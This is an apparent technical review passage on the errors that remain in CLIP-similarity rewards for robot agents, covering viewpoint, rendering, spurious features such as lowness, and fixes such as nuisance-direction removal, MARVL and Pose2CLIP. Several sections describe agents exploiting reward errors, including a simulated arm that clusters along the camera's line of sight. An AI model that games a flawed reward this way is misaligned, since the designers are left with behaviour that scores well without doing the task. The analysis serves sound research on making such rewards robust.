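Rescaling the averaged prompt ḡ is harmless because its length is fixed throughout training. On the image side, the length of s̄ changes from frame to frame and is smaller when the views look less alike, so dividing by it would raise the positive scores of frames whose views differ. Ateş and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores.

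Their projected reward introduces a small effect of the opposite kind, because it squares a distance. With P as the projection matrix from before, the mean over the views is

1 − ½‖P(s̄ − g)‖² − (1/(2V)) Σ_v ‖P(s_v − s̄)‖²

The last term penalizes disagreement between the views. If g·b is 0.90 and the similarity difference varies between cameras with a standard deviation of 0.02, the penalty for disagreement along the difference direction is about 0.001. That is less than a tenth of image A's lead over image B at a projection strength of 0.9, but it slightly favors arm positions that look alike from all sides.

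There is little evidence that using several views helps. Ateş and colleagues show one moment when the six scores differ substantially, and two recorded episodes in which the mean is smoother than the wide camera's score. An average of six noisy signals is usually smoother than one of them, and smoothness alone doesn't show that a reward tracks progress more closely. In training, agents with a single prompt for the whole task failed with either one camera or six. Ateş and colleagues describe no agent with stage-specific prompts and only one camera, so the extra views' contribution to the 98% success rate is unknown.

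The extra views also take more compute than extra wordings. The text encoder processes each wording once, while six cameras require six renders and six passes through the image encoder at every scored step.

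## Errors that remain after all three corrections

Baseline projection, modality-gap correction and prompt ensembles address different errors, and some errors remain after all three. The table assumes full projection (α = 1), a single goal, and centring as the gap correction.

| Source of error | Baseline projection | Modality-gap correction | Prompt ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene content shared by both prompts | Removed | Reduced if the text is centred | Untouched |
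| Constant offset between images and text | Mostly removed, but projection adds a constant of its own | Removed | Untouched |
| Template wording | Reduced if both prompts use the same template | Mostly untouched | Reduced |
| Camera viewpoint | Reduced, or possibly worsened by a poor baseline | Untouched, or possibly worsened by rescaling the images | Untouched |
| Rendering style | Reduced, or possibly worsened by a poor baseline | Untouched, or possibly worsened by rescaling the images | Slightly reduced if the templates name different styles |
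| Features that accompany the goal word | Untouched, possibly worsened | Untouched | Untouched |
| Distinctions the encoder does not represent | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

The constant offset is harmless when there is only one prompt and episodes have a fixed length. Errors from viewpoint, rendering, accompanying features and missing distinctions are more serious, because an agent can encounter them even after every correction.

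### Camera viewpoint

The plot in which *MARVL*'s frames cluster by camera rather than by task was made with t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional points onto a page while trying to keep neighbours together. Distances between clusters in the plot mean little, and *MARVL* gives no number for the effect. *MARVL* also tests the reward directly by replaying a successful episode and switching to a random camera every five steps. The original model's reward fluctuated drastically with the switches, although the arm was making steady progress. The camera therefore changes the image embedding partly along the direction of the goal prompt's embedding, which the plot alone could not establish.

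Most training runs keep the camera still, but a humanoid can still change the side it shows to the camera by turning on the spot. Projection cancels this change only to the extent that it affects both prompts equally. Turning a kneeling robot side-on makes its bent legs easier to see, so the similarity to "a humanoid robot kneeling" should rise more than the similarity to "a humanoid robot", which would merely teach the robot to kneel side-on.

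A camera angle that hides a mistake is a worse problem. Rocamonde and colleagues explicitly rule out "kneeling in the air" in their rating criteria, but from some angles a knee just above the floor looks the same as one resting on it. If two states produce identical pictures, any image encoder gives them identical embeddings, and no operation on the embeddings can separate them. Averaging over several cameras can help, because the extra pictures add information.

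### Rendering style

In the kneeling task, new textures raised the success rate by 55 percentage points, and then a new camera raised it by another nine. These results don't establish that textures matter more, because Rocamonde and colleagues did not test the new camera with the old textures. The nine points measure only the camera's effect after the textures were improved. The new camera was both fixed in place and angled slightly downwards, so the test can't separate the effects of those two changes.

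Cui, Liu and colleagues found a similar effect of textures on a different task. In *GROVE*, they used the method of Rocamonde and colleagues to train a humanoid to bow, and human raters scored how well it completed the task from 0 to 10. Improved textures raised the score from 1.7 to 3.5, which is still low.

A rendering style that adds the same vector to every frame's embedding only shifts the reward by a constant, which the corrections address. But a crude style can also make the encoder less sensitive to the pose, which they don't address. Suppose it halves the difference in reward between kneeling and standing while leaving the random variation between frames unchanged. Doubling the reward restores the difference but doubles the variation too. This would explain why no projection strength produced a successful agent in the untextured MountainCar, where the encoder may have responded too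 weakly to the car's position.

### Features that accompany the goal word

The word "kneeling" describes bent knees, but a kneeling body is also lower than a standing one. If CLIP associates the word with low bodies, the direction from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" represents low height as well as bent knees. Projection keeps both because only the goal prompt implies them.

Suppose a standing robot has a similarity difference Δ of −0.010. Kneeling adds 0.020 for lowering the body and 0.020 for bending the knees. Falling flat adds 0.040 for lowering the body much further and 0.005 for bending the knees slightly. With g·b = 0.90 as before, these invented numbers give the following rewards.

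| Frame | Similarity to goal | Similarity to baseline | Difference Δ | Full-projection reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.270 | 0.240 | 0.030 | 0.9878 |
| Fallen | 0.255 | 0.220 | 0.035 | 0.9894 |
| Standing | 0.260 | 0.270 | −0.010 | 0.9698 |

The raw reward ranks the kneeling robot first. A fallen robot looks less like a typical picture of a robot, so its similarity to both prompts is lower. Projection discards this shared drop and ranks the fallen robot first. Partial projection keeps the kneeling robot ahead when α is below about 0.68, but not at the 0.9 that Ateş and colleagues used for their robot arm.

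Averaging over templates doesn't help, since every template contains the word "kneeling". Centring the text doesn't help either, because it leaves the difference between the two prompts unchanged.

A different baseline can cancel the effect of the robot being low, but may introduce another error. For example, the kneeling, fallen and standing frames might have similarities of 0.25, 0.28 and 0.23 to the baseline "a humanoid robot lying on the floor". Subtracting these from the frames' similarities to the goal gives 0.020, −0.025 and 0.030, so the standing robot scores highest. A softmax over the goal and both baselines does better, giving 0.84 for kneeling, 0.08 for fallen and 0.27 for standing at a temperature of 0.01. But the designer has to anticipate that the robot might fall in order to include the lying baseline.

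The published kneeling runs used the raw reward, so they don't test whether full projection would favour a fall.

Bird photographs provide better evidence that a difference direction can contain an accompanying feature. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, used Waterbirds, a collection in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. They measured the cosine between CLIP's embedding of each class prompt and its embeddings of prompts describing the two backgrounds:

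| Class prompt | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Waterbird | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Changing the prompt from landbird to waterbird raises the similarity to water by 0.04 and lowers the similarity to land by 0.10. The dot product of the two difference vectors, landbird to waterbird and land to water, is therefore 0.14. It would be zero if the backgrounds were irrelevant to the class direction.

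CLIP is less accurate when the bird and the background don't match. Chuang and colleagues divided photographs of birds into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. The CLIP ViT-L/14 model classified 84.4% of the photographs correctly overall, but only 45.3% in its worst group.

This result is more relevant to projection than most classification results because a two-class classifier uses only the similarity difference, which also determines the full-projection reward. The classifier chooses the waterbird whenever s·g − s·b is positive, where g and b are the two class prompts. The background still causes errors even though the part shared by the prompts cancels in this difference.

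### Distinctions the encoder does not represent

CLIP may confuse crossed arms and hands on hips with plain standing. The rating criteria for these two poses rely on fine distinctions. Hands that touch without crossing don't count as crossed arms, and hands on the chest don't count as hands on the hips.

Suppose s and s′ are the embeddings of images of crossed and hanging arms. Any linear correction replaces the goal embedding g with another fixed vector w, so the difference in reward is (s − s′)·w. If s and s′ are equal, this difference is zero for every w. A non-linear function of the embedding doesn't help either, because equal inputs give equal outputs.

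In practice, the two embeddings are probably close but not equal. A correction that enlarges their small difference also enlarges any noise in the same direction.

A success rate of 0% could mean that the image encoder failed to capture the arms or that the text embedding pointed the wrong way. To find out which, a designer could label frames of both poses and train a linear classifier on their image embeddings. If the classifier separates the poses on new frames, the embeddings contain the information, and a better prompt or correction might use it. If it fails despite plenty of labelled frames, no choice of w is likely to work. Rocamonde and colleagues report no such test, so it remains a conjecture that CLIP fails to capture these poses.

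### Why optimisation magnifies the remaining errors

An error that looks small in an average frame can matter much more after training, because the agent searches for states that score high along whatever direction the correction has kept.

Suppose that, across the states a robot can reach, real progress contributes a standard deviation of 0.020 to the reward and an independent error contributes 0.010. Suppose also that both are normally distributed and that the error averages zero across all frames. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 random frames is expected to score about 0.072 above average, and a fifth of that comes from the error. In the highest-scoring of a million frames, the expected error is about 0.022, more than twice the error's standard deviation.

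Reducing an error is therefore especially valuable when an agent optimises the reward. If a correction halves the standard deviation of the error to 0.005, the expected error in the best of 1,000 frames falls from about 0.015 to 0.004. But this calculation understates the error later in training, because it assumes that better states can always be found. Once the robot is balanced with both knees on the floor, it can't do the task any better, so any further increase in reward has to come from the error.

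Full projection makes some of these searches easier because a frame that resembles neither prompt can still score well, as the empty floor did in the earlier thought experiment.

The Stanford students whose CLIP agents failed in Minigrid saw a clear case of an agent exploiting a visual error, though with a different kind of scorer. They trained a simulated arm to reach a red target and used Gemma-3, a generative model, to generate a numerical reward from the picture. Before training, this number followed the distance to the target reasonably well when the gripper moved across the picture, but not when it moved towards or away from the camera. After training, more than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, and the arm reached the target in only 7% of episodes.

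The students did not repeat this test with CLIP, so it is only an analogy for a similarity reward. But a CLIP reward computed from one camera's images also has little information about depth, and full projection would not add any.

Rocamonde and colleagues recommend independent monitoring of agents trained on automated feedback. For a kneeling robot, a simple check would be to read its knee positions from the simulator. A check that uses the same CLIP model as the reward would probably make the same errors.

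### Removing named directions

Instead of keeping the direction between two prompts, a designer can name the unwanted features and remove their directions. Chuang and colleagues do this to the text embedding. They write prompts that describe the nuisances, such as a land or water background, and put their embeddings in the columns of a matrix A. The projection

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

removes every direction that these columns span. For a reward, P₀g would take the place of g. With a single nuisance direction v of length one, the new reward is

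s·P₀g = s·g − (v·g)(s·v)

It subtracts the frame's similarity to the nuisance, weighted by how much of the nuisance the goal prompt contains.

Removing nuisance directions is closely related to the methods that use a baseline. If the designer chooses the baseline embedding b as the nuisance direction and g·b is 0.90, the reward becomes s·g − 0.9 s·b, which is almost the subtraction reward. Baseline projection keeps a single direction and nuisance removal takes out a few, but both score the image along one fixed vector.

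Using a baseline prompt and removing named directions differ mainly in what the designer must know beforehand. A baseline prompt can cancel a feature nobody has thought of, provided the feature affects both prompts equally. To remove named directions, the designer must first list the nuisances, and everything not on the list stays, whether useful or harmful.

In the fallen-robot example, the designer could name lowness as the attribute to remove and represent it by the difference between the embeddings of a robot close to the ground and an upright one. If this removed exactly the contribution of lowness from Δ, the kneeling robot would score 0.010, the fallen one −0.005 and the standing one −0.010. The ranking would then be correct, but kneeling's lead over standing would fall from 0.040 to 0.020, because rewarding lowness also helped guide a robot that had not yet started to kneel.

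The named direction must also match how the image embedding changes. Suppose brightening a lamp changes the image embedding by c, which raises the raw reward by c·g = 0.02. If v is the text direction for brightness, with v·g = 0.3 and c·v = 0.03, removing v subtracts only 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009. More than half of the lamp's effect on the reward remains, because adding the word "bright" to a text and brightening a picture change the embeddings in different directions.

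Chuang and colleagues allow for errors in the named directions by adding pairs of prompts that should mean the same after the projection, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". With z_i and z_j as the embeddings of a pair and S as the set of pairs, they look for the matrix P that minimises

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pz_i − Pz_j‖²

The solution is

P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j)ᵀ)⁻¹

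For one pair, the added factor multiplies the component along the direction between the two embeddings by 1/(1 + λ‖z_i − z_j‖²). With λ = 100 and a squared distance of 0.2, about a twentieth of that component remains. For the humanoid, suitable pairs might describe it kneeling on a light floor and on a dark one.

On Waterbirds, the pairs made a large difference. CLIP ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 48.1% with the plain projection and to 74.0% with the calibrated one. Its average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 83.6% with the plain projection, but only to 78.7% with the calibrated one. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, the plain projection lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 71.1%, while the calibrated one raised it to 76.1%. Chuang and colleagues report identical plain-projection figures for two other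 combinations of model and dataset, which looks like a copying error, so they are best left aside.

A language model can supply the list of nuisances. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, asked one for the "biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds" and received answers such as "water background" and "land background". Their method, RoboShot, uses the difference between the embeddings of two such answers as v and removes it from the image:

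s ← s − (s·v / v·v) v

It then rescales the image embedding to length one. RoboShot also asks for true differences, such as beak length, and strengthens those directions.

For a reward, removing the nuisance direction v from the text embedding is safer than removing it from the image embedding s. Before rescaling, both give the same dot product. But rescaling the image embedding to unit length divides its score by √(1 − (s·v)²), which is smaller when the nuisance is stronger, so some of the nuisance's influence returns. For example, if a frame originally had a dot product of 0.2 with v and scores 0.270 after the removal, rescaling raises its score to about 0.276.

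Adila and colleagues give an example of imperfect naming. The embedding of a landbird over water has a weight of 0.7 on the concept of water and 0.3 on the concept of a landbird. The named direction is also mixed, with a weight of 0.9 on water and 0.1 on landbird. Removing it changes the water weight to −0.02 and the landbird weight to 0.22. The classifier now gives the right answer, but the landbird weight has fallen by about a quarter.

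They also derive a bound on how much of a harmful concept remains. If the harmful concept has weight γ in the named direction, and each of the other k − 1 concepts adds random noise with variance σ², then for a single named direction the expected remaining share is at most

(k − 1)σ² / γ²

With 100 concepts, σ = 0.05 and γ = 1, the bound is about 25%. It assumes that concepts correspond to perpendicular directions, so it is more useful for showing how noise accumulates than for predicting the error of a particular CLIP reward.

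On Waterbirds, RoboShot raised CLIP ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 54.4%. Removing directions alone accounted for most of this gain, reaching 50.4%. With ALIGN, a similar image-text model, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%.

The quality of the list matters too. The 54.4% result came from using ChatGPT's suggestions, while suggestions from three weaker language models gave between 32.4% and 39.9%. On PACS, a dataset that mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, suggestions from all three weaker models lowered worst-group accuracy below that of the uncorrected model, although Adila and colleagues conclude that RoboShot still outperforms the uncorrected model with weaker language models.

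These are all classification results, so they don't show what an agent would do with a corrected reward. A list that covers the nuisances in a fixed set of photographs may miss the ones that an agent discovers during training.

### Changing the encoder or the scorer

Fine-tuning the image encoder instead of keeping it frozen can also reduce the remaining errors. *MARVL* does this to separate what is in the scene from where the camera stands. It starts with two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one for the scene and one for the viewpoint. A decoder learns to rebuild an image from two others, taking the scene from one and the viewpoint from the other. This pushes camera information out of the scene embedding. Another loss keeps the scene embedding aligned with CLIP's text embeddings, so that prompts still work.

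The fine-tuning takes about two hours and uses 500 images that the simulator renders automatically. Afterwards, the reward stayed consistent when the camera switched every five steps, and agents trained under three different camera settings all reached high success rates on two tasks. On a different simulated robot, agents that used the fine-tuned encoder did much better than agents that used the original, even though the fine-tuning had included no pictures of that robot. *MARVL* reports these results as curves, and those for the switching test come from single episodes.

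Fine-tuning still requires the designer to choose which nuisance the encoder should ignore, using pairs of pictures instead of words. The training pairs vary the camera, so there is no reason to expect the encoder to ignore lighting as well. The fine-tuning also doesn't deal with features such as lowness, which belong to the scene.

Cui and colleagues compute the reward without a rendered picture. Their network, Pose2CLIP, takes the humanoid's joint angles and predicts the embedding that CLIP would give to a high-quality picture of that pose. To create the training targets, they rendered body poses from five viewpoints and averaged the image embeddings for each pose. The final dataset has 1.7 million frames.

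During training, the reward then depends only on the pose, so the robot can't increase it by moving somewhere brighter or turning to a better camera angle. In a test on five instructions, replacing ordinary CLIP embeddings with Pose2CLIP raised the task-completion score given by human raters from 6.11 to 6.79 and cut training time from 59 to 16 minutes. The naturalness of the movements hardly changed.

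On the bowing task, the complete GROVE system scored 6.28, but it also includes a reward written by a language model, so the score doesn't measure the effect of Pose2CLIP alone. Pose2CLIP needs access to the joint angles, and a reward based only on the robot's pose can't detect whether a drawer is open. Since Pose2CLIP imitates CLIP, it has the same associations and misses the same distinctions.

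A generative model can take a picture as input and write a reward, without using a single similarity score. In the Stanford project, Gemma-3 with a few scored example pictures reached 100% success in Minigrid and 93% in Taxi, where the projected CLIP reward had produced 0%. Training with the generative rewards was 20 to 50 times slower than with the environments' ordinary rewards.

The better scorer did not prevent the failure along the camera's line of sight, because the failure came partly from the rendered image. The arm's success rate rose from 7% to 41% when the students rendered half of the parallel training environments from the front and half from the side.
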